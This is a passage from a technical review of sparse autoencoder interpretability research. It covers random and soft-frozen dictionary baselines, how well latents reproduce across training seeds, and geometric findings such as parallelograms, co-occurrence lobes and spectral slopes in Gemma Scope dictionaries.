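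But a latent doesn't need to match a feature exactly to carry a lot of information about it. Even a latent that starts at right angles to a feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, and the one that starts nearest can reach 0.67. The cosine between two random directions in this space is typically about 0.02. The encoder is also unconstrained, so a latent can learn to fire at exactly the right times while its decoder direction remains mostly random. The soft-frozen dictionary is better described as constrained than as random.

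Tightening the constraint partly answers this objection. With a required cosine of 0.95, only 10% of each direction's squared length is free. Explained variance fell to 0.69 and the causal editing score to 0.68, both well below the scores with full training but far above those with a fully frozen decoder. The score for probing with one latent fell only from 0.66 to 0.64.

Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 because ordinary training seemed to move directions very little at first. In one JumpReLU SAE, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, against 0.86 at the end, and most decoder directions were still close to where they started. They suggest that SAEs may reduce their error mostly by making small adjustments to random directions, a process known as lazy training.

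An independent test gives mixed support. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) trained small TopK dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B with only 12 million tokens. The directions free to move ended with a median cosine of 0.23 to their starting points, which is hard to reconcile with lazy training over a whole run. However, the fully trained dictionary beat the soft-frozen one by a factor of only 1.19 in his causal test, which measures how much predictions change after deleting one latent.

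Noël also compared six dictionaries that shared a random start, two of them soft-frozen. He first deleted each latent at the token where it fired most strongly, which is the usual practice. That token often differed between dictionaries, and the latent's importance seemed to differ too. When he measured every dictionary at the same tokens, the difference in importance nearly vanished. Among the latents he could compare this way (about half of the sample on Gemma-2-2B), importance hardly depended on whether a latent's direction had been free to move.

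### Tests that separate trained from random dictionaries

TopK was the exception in the synthetic data, but on real activations from Gemma-2-2B it didn't clearly beat its frozen versions. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that its earlier success was an artefact of the simplified data. That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The frozen versions score well for every design, so these tests may be unable to detect correct directions. A TopK SAE that had found more of Gemma's true features might get the same scores.

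More demanding tests do find differences. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on how GPT-2 small identifies which of two people a sentence refers to. When they edited a few latents to control the model's answer, a dictionary with a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained ones. The features relevant to this task are known in advance, which makes a wrong direction easier to detect.

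Randomising the language model instead of the dictionary gives a similar contrast. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs had reconstruction and interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained models. But in chess, where features can be checked against the position of every piece, the gap between trained and random models is large.

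Fidelity is a weak guide even among ordinary, fully trained dictionaries. According to Bal's summary, SAEBench, which covers more than 200 SAEs, found that gains on proxy measures don't reliably improve practical performance. In that benchmark, for example, Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct slightly worse but show less absorption.

Bal's own experiments also show that a correct direction doesn't guarantee a correct firing pattern. In a badly trained SAE, 17 of 22 features matched a decoder direction with an absolute cosine of at least 0.90, but the matching latent never fired when the feature was present. In a well-trained SAE, this happened for 2 of 22. One cause is that networks sometimes store two features in exactly opposite directions. The absolute cosine ignores sign, so one latent looks like a match for both features, though it can fire for only one of them.

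### Random dictionaries as a control for geometry

The frozen baselines matter most for claims about decoder directions, because a frozen decoder keeps the random directions it had before training. Any cluster or parallelogram among those directions is due to chance, yet the dictionary still explains 57% of the variance.

The soft-frozen dictionary explains 79% of the variance but can only weakly reproduce the model's geometry. If a large group of latents all lean as far as they can towards one shared direction, the cosine between any two of them is about $0.6 \times 0.6$, or 0.36. Two latents on their own can lean towards each other and reach a cosine of 0.96, but a hundred can't average much more than 0.45. A tight cluster of a hundred features with cosines of 0.9 would therefore look loose at best. A dictionary can have this much distortion and still reach an explained variance of 0.79,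 which is a respectable score for a published SAE.

Random directions are less of a problem for claims about reconstructed activations. The limits on distances depend only on the size of the reconstruction error, so they apply equally to the soft-frozen dictionary and to any other dictionary with an explained variance of 0.79. Claims about firing patterns may also hold, since the soft-frozen latents scored nearly as well as ordinary ones on the description test. Grouping latents by which ones fire together could therefore be sound even if the angles between the dictionary's directions are mostly noise.

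Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongby any new SAE design, with several random starts, and examining the gap on each measure separately. A geometric result can be tested the same way, by repeating the analysis with a random or soft-frozen dictionary and checking whether the result remains. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) ran this control on a method that detects supervised fine-tuning by comparing graphs built through an SAE. With the trained dictionary, the overlap between graphs was 15.9 standard deviations below what different training seeds would produce. With 32,768 random directions and about the same sparsity, it was 16.4 standard deviations below. The paper therefore treats the detection as real but not as evidence about the SAE's features, and notes that the control used only one random dictionary.

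## Dictionaries retrained from a different random start

Retraining a dictionary from a different random start tests whether a geometric result depends on one particular training run, whereas replacing it with a random dictionary tests whether the result depends on learned directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) retrained a dictionary with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B and found that the two runs shared only about 30% of their latents.

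### Matching two dictionaries

An SAE starts training with random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. To test reproducibility, researchers train two SAEs with the same settings on the same text and change only the seed. The latents come out in a different order each time, so researchers have to pair them before comparing the dictionaries. They can pair each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, measured by the cosine between decoder directions, or use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine.

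*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) defines three scores:

- **Mean max cosine** is the average cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary.
- **Fraction paired** is the share of latents whose nearest neighbour has a cosine above 0.7.
- **Shared features** is the strictest. It runs the Hungarian algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder's, and counts a latent only if both runs pick the same partner and both cosines exceed 0.7.

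A mean cosine has to be compared with a baseline, because random directions also have nearest neighbours. Among $n$ random directions in $d$ dimensions, the one nearest to a given direction has a cosine somewhat below $\sqrt{2 \ln n / d}$. This cosine is about 0.15 for 32,768 latents in 768 dimensions and about 0.35 for 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of neural networks that solve physics equations, describes a mean matched cosine of about 0.35 as low consistency. That value is more than twice the random level in the larger space but no higher than the random level in the smaller one. The two scores with a threshold of 0.7 don't have this problem, since random directions in spaces of this size almost never have a cosine that high.

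### Shared latents in Pythia, Llama and GPT-2

Paulo and Belrose used the strictest score. In their main experiment, they trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of Pythia-160M's sixth MLP, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order each time. Two runs shared 42% of their latents. Most pairs of latents had either a high or a low cosine similarity.

They then trained seven more SAEs, for nine in total. About 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of appearing in each other run, only about 1% would have had no match. So latents vary in how often they recur, from those found in many runs to those found in only one.

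The unmatched latents tend to be the ones that fire least often and to have less accurate descriptions, but some have a clear meaning. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it. A map of legal concepts drawn from the other dictionary might not include this latent.

Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Latents in two Gemma Scope dictionaries may therefore match partly because they had the same initialization, which can make a public collection look more reproducible than it is.

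How much two runs overlap depends heavily on the training method. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for ReLU and Gated SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap for individual latents, using GPT-2's residual stream at layer 7 and 16,384 latents. For each latent, they estimated the probability that a new run would contain a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's own. They called a latent stable if this probability was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%.

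| Design | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 3.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 11.8% |

BatchTopK with 64 active latents was almost identical to TopK. Within each design, more active latents raised explained variance and lowered the stable share. Choosing the dictionary with the best reconstruction from this table would give one of the less reproducible ones, although JumpReLU reaches the top score with far fewer unstable latents than TopK.

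The effect of dictionary size is less consistent. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and concluded that SAEs diverge with scale. Gerasimov and colleagues found that increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents raised the unstable share from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M, but lowered it from 8% to 5% at the same layer of GPT-2.

### Reconstruction settles before the directions do

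Some disagreement between runs comes from stopping training too early, which can't be detected from the reconstruction error. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, presented at ICML 2026, Liu tracked reconstruction error and agreement between runs in a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113, whose activations have 128 dimensions. The reconstruction error stopped falling by the 20th pass over the data. Over those passes, the mean max cosine between runs was indistinguishable from that of random dictionaries. It then rose for more than 1,000 further passes and levelled off at 0.73, 2.44 times the random level of about 0.30.

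Liu found the same lag in Pythia-70M, 160M and 410M. At layer 21 of Pythia-410M, dictionaries of every size tested ended at 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level, given enough training. This multiple is higher than in the arithmetic model, but the agreement is probably lower, because the random level is only about 0.11 with a few thousand latents in 1,024 dimensions. The cosine would therefore be around 0.5. Interpreting such a result requires both the cosine and its baseline.

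A second ICML study, *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, reports that decoder agreement was within 1.5% of the random level when reconstruction appeared to have converged. These runs had limited compute and reused a stored set of activations. Longer training raised the agreement between directions, but agreement in when the latents fired and how they affected the model lagged further behind.

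The soft-frozen dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues suggest why the lag is possible. Their explained variance came within about six percentage points of that of fully trained dictionaries. Yet if two of them started from different seeds, and one latent in each moved as far as allowed towards the same feature, those two latents would have a cosine of only about 0.36. Dictionaries can therefore reach most of their reconstruction score before two runs could agree by the usual threshold.

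High agreement early in training can also be spurious. When Liu's training procedure restarted latents that had stopped firing, the mean max cosine jumped to 0.888 at the tenth pass, then fell below the level reached without restarts. Stopping at the tenth pass would have overstated the agreement between the dictionaries.

### More training text

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much text an SAE needs. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. In one ReLU configuration for Gemma-2-2B, loss recovered was already 99.3% with 5 million tokens, against 99.5% for the reference. The latents took much longer to match:

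| Tokens | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

A latent has the "same partner" when the encoder and decoder matchings agree on its counterpart, and it is "shared" when both cosines also exceed 0.7. At 5 million tokens, most BatchTopK latents had an identifiable counterpart, but the average decoder cosine was only 0.45. This puts the directions 63 degrees apart, which is too far for any study of angles.

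These figures come from comparing a small run with a large one, and they may overstate how much two independent runs would share. Ghosh and colleagues describe three matched pairs in detail, and in two of them the latent has the same index number in both dictionaries. With thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely unless the runs had started from the same weights.

More data may not remove the disagreement entirely. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the directions converge as data grows, but only if training finds the best solution and all the best solutions have the same directions. In GPT-2 experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, the unstable share fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

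### Subspaces that survive retraining

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that many unstable latents are different descriptions of the same region of activation space. Several directions within a subspace can be exchanged for others without changing the reconstruction, as in the rotation argument. To test whether this is enough to produce instability, they trained TopK SAEs on artificial activations with 32 dimensions and 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 features in nearly every run. Latents for the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the subspace they spanned was more similar between runs than expected by chance.

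For GPT-2, they trained 96 SAEs and found the leading dimensions of the unstable latents' directions in one run. These dimensions accounted for the unstable directions in other runs almost as well as for those in the original run. Measured by effective rank, the unstable latents occupied 59 to 65% of the 768 available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable latents.

That is still 450 to 500 dimensions. A random subspace of 460 dimensions would contain 60% of the squared length of an arbitrary direction, so agreement about a region this large is much less informative than agreement about a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

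Bhalla and colleagues attribute the instability to curvature. If a concept lies along a curve, several sets of directions can cover it equally well, so two runs can find different sets without either being wrong. In the earlier example of a circle covered by eight directions, a second run could rotate all eight by any angle. Each would still lie within 22.5 degrees of a direction from the first run, which is a cosine of at least 0.92. All eight would count as shared under the usual threshold, although their positions on the circle are arbitrary.

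Some disagreement between runs does not look like a change of basis. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether matched latents have similar effects on the output of two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a latent's contribution from the activations and ran the rest of the model, then did the same with its match from another run. A pair passed if the two changes in the output differed by at most half the size of the first. In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. None passed when the second dictionary had random decoder directions or when Li shuffled the matches.

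Most failures were pairs with low cosines, but close directions weren't sufficient. Among pairs whose encoder and decoder cosines both exceeded 0.7, between 11% and 41% failed, depending on the setting. Much of the reason is visible at the layer itself. If $c$ is the cosine between two decoder directions, $\rho$ the cosine between the latents' strengths across all inputs, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths, the squared difference between their contributions, relative to the first, is

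$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho .$$

Two latents can point in the same direction and still fire on different parts of the image. If their directions are identical and their overall strengths are equal ($c = r = 1$), a $\rho$ of 0.8 gives 0.4, above the 0.25 that corresponds to Li's limit.

Li also tried to rebuild each latent's contribution as a weighted sum of all the latents in the other dictionary. Each setting had between 544 and 2,048 pairs with low cosines, and this succeeded for at most 11 of them. If the other run had merely split a latent into pieces, that latent should have been easier to recover. The other dictionary may span the right directions but still lack latents that fire on the right inputs. Li trained the SAEs on only 4,000 images, so more data might have narrowed the gap.

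### What a retraining check protects

The usual agreement scores are too lenient for studying angles between decoder directions. Two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart. Two latents at right angles in one run could therefore have partners that point the same way in the next, and both would count as shared. The analyst should measure the angle in each run and report how much it varies.

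Clusters also need to be checked across the retrained dictionaries. At 42% overlap, a cluster of ten latents would keep about four members if its latents were no more stable than average. Repeating the clustering on each dictionary shows whether the matching latents still group together. Some clusters will probably fail this test for reasons unrelated to any concept, as with the GPT-2 latents that massive activations make unstable.

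Counts of latents for a concept, or of clusters in a dictionary, also describe only one run until several runs give similar numbers. To reduce this dependence on a single run, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, its explained variance was close to that of an ordinary dictionary. Some latents became less reproducible during that training, so unstable directions seem to help reconstruction.

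The span of a group of latents may be sound even if the individual directions change. One can also test the span without retraining, by projecting the original activations for the concept onto it and computing how much of their variance it contains. If a second dictionary is available, the overlap between the two spans should be well above that of random subspaces. A plane in 768 dimensions contains on average 0.3% of the squared length of a random direction, so high overlap between two planes is strong evidence that the span is sound.

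Distances between reconstructed activations depend even less on which directions a dictionary uses. If activations have a typical length of 1 and two dictionaries each have an FVU of 0.15, the typical distance between their reconstructions of the same activation is at most $2\sqrt{0.15}$, or about 0.77, whatever latents they use.

### Agreement without correctness

Agreement between runs is evidence that the data and training method determine a direction, and it is better evidence than a readable description. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, descriptions of the latents could still score well, but the share of stable latents fell sharply.

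A training method can also produce the same error in every run. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an SAE with too few active latents mixes features that occur together. Those mixtures follow from correlations in the data, so they should reappear with a new seed. The L1 penalty makes dictionaries more reproducible but causes shrinkage in every run. Comparing runs also can't reveal a feature that all of them leave in the residual.

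## Parallelograms and clusters among Gemma dictionary directions

Li and colleagues looked for structure in the decoder directions, which fidelity scores hardly test and retraining can change. They report parallelograms formed by a few related concepts, broad clusters of latents that fire together, and a cloud of directions that stretches much further along some dimensions than others. The evidence is stronger for some of these findings than for others. The parallelograms they show come from raw activations, not from a dictionary.

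### The dictionaries and their published fidelity

The dictionaries come from Gemma Scope and are JumpReLU SAEs. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes their training and evaluation. Those with about 16,000 latents were trained on 4 billion tokens. For the clusters, Li and colleagues used a dictionary for the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 41. One appendix uses a version with an L0 of 176.

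Li and colleagues give no fidelity score for any of these dictionaries. Lieberum and colleagues plotted explained variance and splice loss against L0. Neuronpedia, a site for browsing dictionaries, gives exact figures in *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* for a similar dictionary with the same layer and width but an L0 of about 80. That dictionary explains 75% of the variance, and splicing it in raises the model's loss from 2.94 to 3.05. Deleting the activation raises it to 12.44, so loss recovered is 99%.

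The dictionary with an L0 of 41 has about half as many active latents, so it probably explains less than 75% of the variance and has a splice loss above 0.11. Even at 75%, which is an FVU of 0.25, a typical distance between activations can change by up to 71%. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* analysed dictionaries for this layer, and its results suggest that part of the missing variance lies in subspaces the dictionary never learned.

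### Parallelograms and distractor directions

Four concepts form a parallelogram if the step from the first to the second equals the step from the third to the fourth. The classic example is man, woman, king and queen. If $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are their vectors, then

$$b - a \approx d - c .$$

If the two steps are parallel but differ in length, the shape is a trapezoid. In either case, one direction seems to represent a relation, such as "make it female" or "go from the country to its capital".

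To find such shapes, Li and colleagues computed the difference between every pair of vectors and grouped similar differences with k-means, a standard clustering method. They first searched the decoder directions and "found mostly noise". They then searched the layer 0 activations, using word pairs with known relations from an existing collection. They chose this layer because many latents in early layers correspond to a single token and their directions closely resemble the activations. Even there, most of the expected parallelograms were badly distorted.

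They attribute the distortion to distractors, directions unrelated to meaning, and mainly to word length. Suppose that going from a country to its capital adds 1 along a "capital" axis, and that each letter adds 0.2 along a "length" axis. Vienna has one letter fewer than Austria, and Bern has seven fewer than Switzerland, so the two steps are $(1, -0.2)$ and $(1, -1.4)$. These steps are 43 degrees apart, but removing the length axis makes them identical.

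Li and colleagues removed the distractors with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which looks for directions $w$ that maximise

$$\frac{w^\top S_{\text{between}}\, w}{w^\top S_{\text{within}}\, w} .$$

Each relation has its own group of differences. $S_{\text{between}}$ is the covariance between these groups, and $S_{\text{within}}$ is the covariance within them. After this projection, the differences formed much tighter clusters, and Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern came much closer to forming a trapezoid. Some of the other distractors had no clear meaning.

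The improvement is hard to judge because LDA is fitted using the relation label of each pair. With 200 differences in 10 groups, the variation within groups spans at most 190 of the 2,304 dimensions. LDA can then find directions along which each group collapses to a single point, even with shuffled labels. Li and colleagues don't describe any test with shuffled labels or on word pairs left out of the fit. Fitting the projection on half of the pairs and measuring the parallelograms in the other half would show how much of the improvement is real.

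The displayed parallelograms come from activations, so errors in a dictionary can't have produced them. The later paper *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025) blurs the distinction between activations and dictionary directions by listing the parallelograms among the structures that SAEs have revealed.

### Why a search among directions can fail or mislead

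The model may still have parallelograms even though the search failed, because the way a dictionary divides up concepts can remove or create them. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes by adding a colour direction to a shape direction. The activations for a red triangle, a red square, a blue triangle and a blue square then form an exact parallelogram. If a dictionary has one latent for each colour and each shape, its four directions are at right angles and form no parallelogram. A dictionary with one latent for each combination has the parallelogram, and it needs one active latent per input instead of two.

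Lieberum and colleagues ask whether SAEs learn such combinations to improve sparsity, as they do in toy models. A parallelogram among decoder directions could therefore reflect a real arrangement of activations without showing that the model has a separate feature for each corner.

Missing latents also hide parallelograms, because each one needs all four corners. If a dictionary contains 60% of the relevant concepts and the gaps are independent, only $0.6^4$, or 13%, of the parallelograms will be complete. The search may also add noise. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are at right angles and have equal length, the differences $b - a$ and $c - a$ have a cosine of 0.5 because they share $a$. Among the 134 million pairs in a dictionary of 16,384 latents, k-means can easily group differences by a shared corner instead of a shared relation.

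If a search did find parallelograms, a frozen-decoder dictionary would be a sensitive control. Among 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the differences within two pairs that have no direction in common almost never have a cosine above 0.2. Repeating the measurement on raw activations would then show whether the relation exists outside the dictionary.

### Latents that fire together

For the second finding, which does concern a dictionary, Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large text collection, through Gemma-2-2B and recorded which latents fired with a strength above 1. They counted two latents as co-occurring if both fired in the same block of 256 tokens, and used at most four blocks from each document.

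Several formulas turn these counts into a similarity between latents. The one that predicted geometry best was the phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

$$\phi = \frac{p_{ij} - p_i\, p_j}{\sqrt{p_i (1 - p_i)\, p_j (1 - p_j)}} .$$

Here $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the shares of blocks in which each latent fires, and $p_{ij}$ is the share in which both do. If two latents each fire in 100 of 1,000 blocks and fire together in 50, $\phi$ is 0.44. If they were independent, they would fire together in about 10 and $\phi$ would be zero.

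Li and colleagues then used spectral clustering, which groups items by pairwise similarity, to divide the latents into what they call lobes. With two lobes, the latents in one fired mainly on code and mathematics, and those in the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

Li and colleagues then tested in two ways whether the lobes matched the geometry:

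- They clustered the latents again by the cosine between decoder directions and measured how much information one set of labels gives about the other. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above that for shuffled labels.
- They trained a logistic regression to predict a latent's lobe from its direction and tested it on the 20% of latents left out of training. It beat the same test with random directions by 74 standard deviations.

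These controls rule out chance, but they don't show that the effect is large, because with more than 16,000 latents even a modest association is many standard deviations from zero. If both clusterings had two groups of equal size, agreement on 64% of the latents, compared with 50% by chance, would be enough to put the association 954 standard deviations from zero.

### What could produce the lobes

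A small component shared by all the latents in a lobe would explain the result. Suppose each code latent has a component of 0.1 along one "code" direction, which is 1% of its squared length. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions has a component of about 0.02 along that direction. Someone who knew the code direction could then tell code latents from the others with 99% accuracy by checking whether this component exceeds 0.05, even if the rest of each latent's direction were random.

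The model's features might be arranged this way, or SAE training might have added the shared component. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an SAE with too low an L0 mixes features that occur together, and they suspect that most SAEs in use have this problem. For example, if some feature is active on every code token, a latent for closing brackets could pick up part of it because brackets are common in code.

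Retraining would not settle the matter, since such a mixture should reappear in every run. Two other checks are more informative:

- **A higher L0:** Gemma Scope includes several sparsity levels for the same layer and width. If the shared component shrinks in the versions with an L0 of 80 and 176, mixing probably caused some of it.
- **Raw activations within code:** An analyst can average the activations of code tokens with closing brackets and subtract the average of code tokens without them. Both averages contain whatever is common to all code, so the subtraction removes it. If the resulting direction still has the code component, the component belongs to the bracket feature.

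Li and colleagues kept the lobes and replaced the directions with random ones, which breaks any link between the two. A frozen-decoder dictionary also has random directions, but its encoder still learns, so training could assign code to latents whose directions happen to align somewhat with code. Computing lobes for such a dictionary would show how much agreement between lobes and directions arises without learned directions.

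Missing latents seem to matter less for lobes with thousands of members than for parallelograms, though the gaps may be larger for some kinds of text than others. Lieberum and colleagues measured splice loss on several parts of the Pile and found it highest on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary proceedings. They suspect this is because the SAEs were trained mostly on English text. The three-lobe division groups parliamentary proceedings with chat and dialogue. A dictionary trained on more languages might group these proceedings differently.

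### A steep spectrum in the middle layers

For the third finding, Li and colleagues treated each decoder direction as a point and computed the covariance of all the points. Its eigenvalues give the variance along each principal component. They fell roughly as a power of their rank, $\lambda_k \propto k^{\alpha}$ with a negative $\alpha$, whereas random directions would give nearly equal eigenvalues. Li and colleagues fitted the slope $\alpha$ to the 100 largest eigenvalues at each layer.

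| Directions | Slope | First eigenvalue relative to the 100th |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | −0.24 | 3.0 |
| Layer 12 | −0.47 | 8.7 |
| Layer 24 | −0.25 | 3.2 |
| 16,384 random directions | – | 1.1 |

The values in the last column follow from the fitted slopes, except for the one in the final row, which comes from random matrix theory. Li and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may be a bottleneck that compresses information into fewer components.

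They also estimated how clustered the cloud is beyond its overall shape, but they describe the result inconsistently. They define "clustering entropy" as the amount by which the cloud's entropy falls below that of a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance, so a higher value means more clustering. Yet they report lower values in the middle layers and describe those layers as the most clustered.

The main control for the spectrum was the same measurement on raw activations, whose eigenvalues fell much more slowly than those of the directions. The steep slope is therefore not a simple copy of the activations' own spectrum. But the two spectra measure different things. If the columns of $D$ are the $m$ decoder directions, then

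$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{x}) = D\, \mathrm{Cov}(z)\, D^\top , \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(d) = \tfrac{1}{m} D D^\top - \bar{d}\,\bar{d}^\top .$$

The covariance of the reconstructions depends on how often and how strongly each latent fires, whereas the covariance of the directions counts every latent once, even one that fires on a single token in a million.

As a result, the second spectrum depends on how training divides latents among subjects. Suppose a tenth of the latents share a component of 0.3 along one direction and the rest have only the component expected by chance. The variance along that direction is then about 20 times the average over all dimensions. So an SAE that splits a few subjects into many narrow latents could have a steep spectrum even if the model's own features were spread evenly.

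Gemma Scope allows a direct test of this explanation. For layer 12, Lieberum and colleagues released dictionaries in six widths from 16,384 to 524,288 latents, with matching sparsity settings, so that others could study how latents split as dictionaries grow. If the slope changes a lot with width, it reflects how latents divide more than it reflects the model. Comparing layers requires dictionaries with a similar L0, since mixing could also vary from layer to layer. Retrained dictionaries would show how much the slope varies by chance. Random directions with the covariance of real activations are a more demanding control than a frozen decoder with uniform random directions, which would give the flat spectrum in the last row of the table.

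### Replications and related results

No published work seems to have replicated these findings with retrained or frozen-decoder dictionaries for Gemma. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of Gemma 3 and uses Matryoshka training. Finding the same lobes and slopes there would show that they don't depend on one model or one SAE design.

The closest related result comes from DINO, a family of image models. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) compared the directions in a DINO dictionary with random directions and with a set spread as far apart as possible. The dictionary had more pairs with large cosines than either set, and its spectrum fell more steeply, which agrees with the third finding. But the concepts fired together without forming clear clusters, so the evidence for lobes is weaker in DINO.

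*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) shows why a geometric score needs a random control. Random dictionaries consistently outscored trained ones on a measure of how well a dictionary's directions cover a set of known concepts. The paper attributes this to random directions being more spread out and so enclosing a larger region. The median distance between two random directions was 1.414, compared with 1.390 and 1.405 in two trained dictionaries. For directions of length 1, these distances correspond to cosines of 0, 0.034 and 0.013, so the ranking was misleading even though typical angles differed only slightly.

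### Whether superposition can explain the geometry

The superposition hypothesis holds that features overlap only because space is limited, so the angles between them should carry no information beyond which features occur together. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (Jake Mendel, Apollo Research, 2024) argues that this account leaves out something important.

Mendel imagines explaining an activation space to someone who must build a functionally equivalent copy. The explanation lists every feature and when it fires, and says the features can be assigned any nearly perpendicular directions. He argues that a model would be less able to use the copy, because the position of each feature matters. Providing the decoder's weights would fix the copy but wouldn't count as an explanation, since nobody understands what information those weights contain.

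His best example is the days of the week, which lie on a circle in the right order. That order is structure beyond the high cosine similarity one would expect between weekdays. He also points to two-dimensional maps of decoder directions, in which related features form rich patterns, and to the way broad features split into related narrow ones in larger dictionaries. He suspects that researchers have missed many structures that are harder to plot than circles, which are easy to see because they lie in a plane.

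Mendel thinks researchers might fill the gap only with separate explanations for separate shapes, or they might add a theory of feature positions to superposition. He also thinks there is a substantial chance that a new theory will replace superposition. To show how that could happen, he imagines a space where the distance between two sentences matches how much they differ in meaning. A sentence about blue boats would be near other sentences about boats and near others about blue things. A clustering method would find both groups, even though the space was built from distances and not from "blue" and "boat" directions. If SAE training is similar to clustering, a dictionary could work fairly well for the same reason.

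The lobes seem to support Mendel, because under superposition a model should keep features apart if they are active at the same time. Lieberum and colleagues similarly suggest that features that do not occur together are the best candidates for sharing space. But Li and colleagues counted co-occurrence over spans of 256 tokens. A latent for brackets and one for variable names can both fire throughout a block of code but never on the same token, in which case overlap causes little interference. Repeating the analysis token by token would show whether the lobes conflict with superposition.

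Mendel's argument also depends on what the angles in a dictionary measure. He supposes that future SAEs will reconstruct perfectly and argues that positions would still need explaining, but current dictionaries don't reconstruct perfectly. If training mixes features that occur together, some of the patterns in his maps come from the SAE. He acknowledges that imperfect reconstruction allows more theories, and that better scores would narrow them down. The experiments with synthetic activations in GPT-2 give his view some independent support, since sums of latents affected the model like real activations only when the cosines between those latents were realistic.

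### Using an imperfect dictionary to find hypotheses

A defender of this work can reply that a dictionary only needs to suggest patterns, not prove them. Peng and colleagues make this case generally in a position paper first released in June 2025. They separate tasks in which a concept is the input, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs, from tasks in which it is the output, such as finding what makes people click on a headline. For the second kind, an SAE can supply candidates such as "economic inequality" or "direct requests". A researcher can then label new headlines for each candidate and test whether it predicts clicks, without using the SAE.

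They accept that a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, and see this as one reason SAEs do worse at detecting known concepts. The loss matters less for discovery, because a missing latent means a missed idea and a bad latent wastes some time, but neither makes a false idea pass an independent test.

This defence extends to geometry when the pattern can be tested on raw activations. An apparent parallelogram among decoder directions suggests a relation between concepts, and new word pairs can test whether that relation holds in the activations. A lobe suggests that features of code share a component, and the comparison of tokens within code can test whether they do. The slope of the spectrum is harder to defend this way because it describes the collection of latents and has no exact counterpart in the activations. The best independent test of the slope is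 whether it stays the same across other dictionaries.

Li and colleagues present the work as exploratory, call their comparisons with atoms, brains and galaxies playful and imprecise, and say they haven't explained why the structure forms. But they took the word pairs for their parallelograms from an existing collection rather than from the dictionary. Their search among decoder directions was useful mainly because its failure led them to the distractors.

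## Days, years and colours as curves in Llama-3.1-8B

The circle of weekdays is the best-known shape that researchers found in a dictionary and then tested without using the dictionary. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles of weekdays, months and years by clustering decoder directions, then showed that two language models use the weekday and month circles to answer calendar questions. Such a shape is called a concept manifold, a low-dimensional curve or surface along which a concept's values are arranged in activation space. Bhalla and colleagues later found that dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B spread each of these shapes over many more latents than its dimension requires.

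### Circles found by clustering directions

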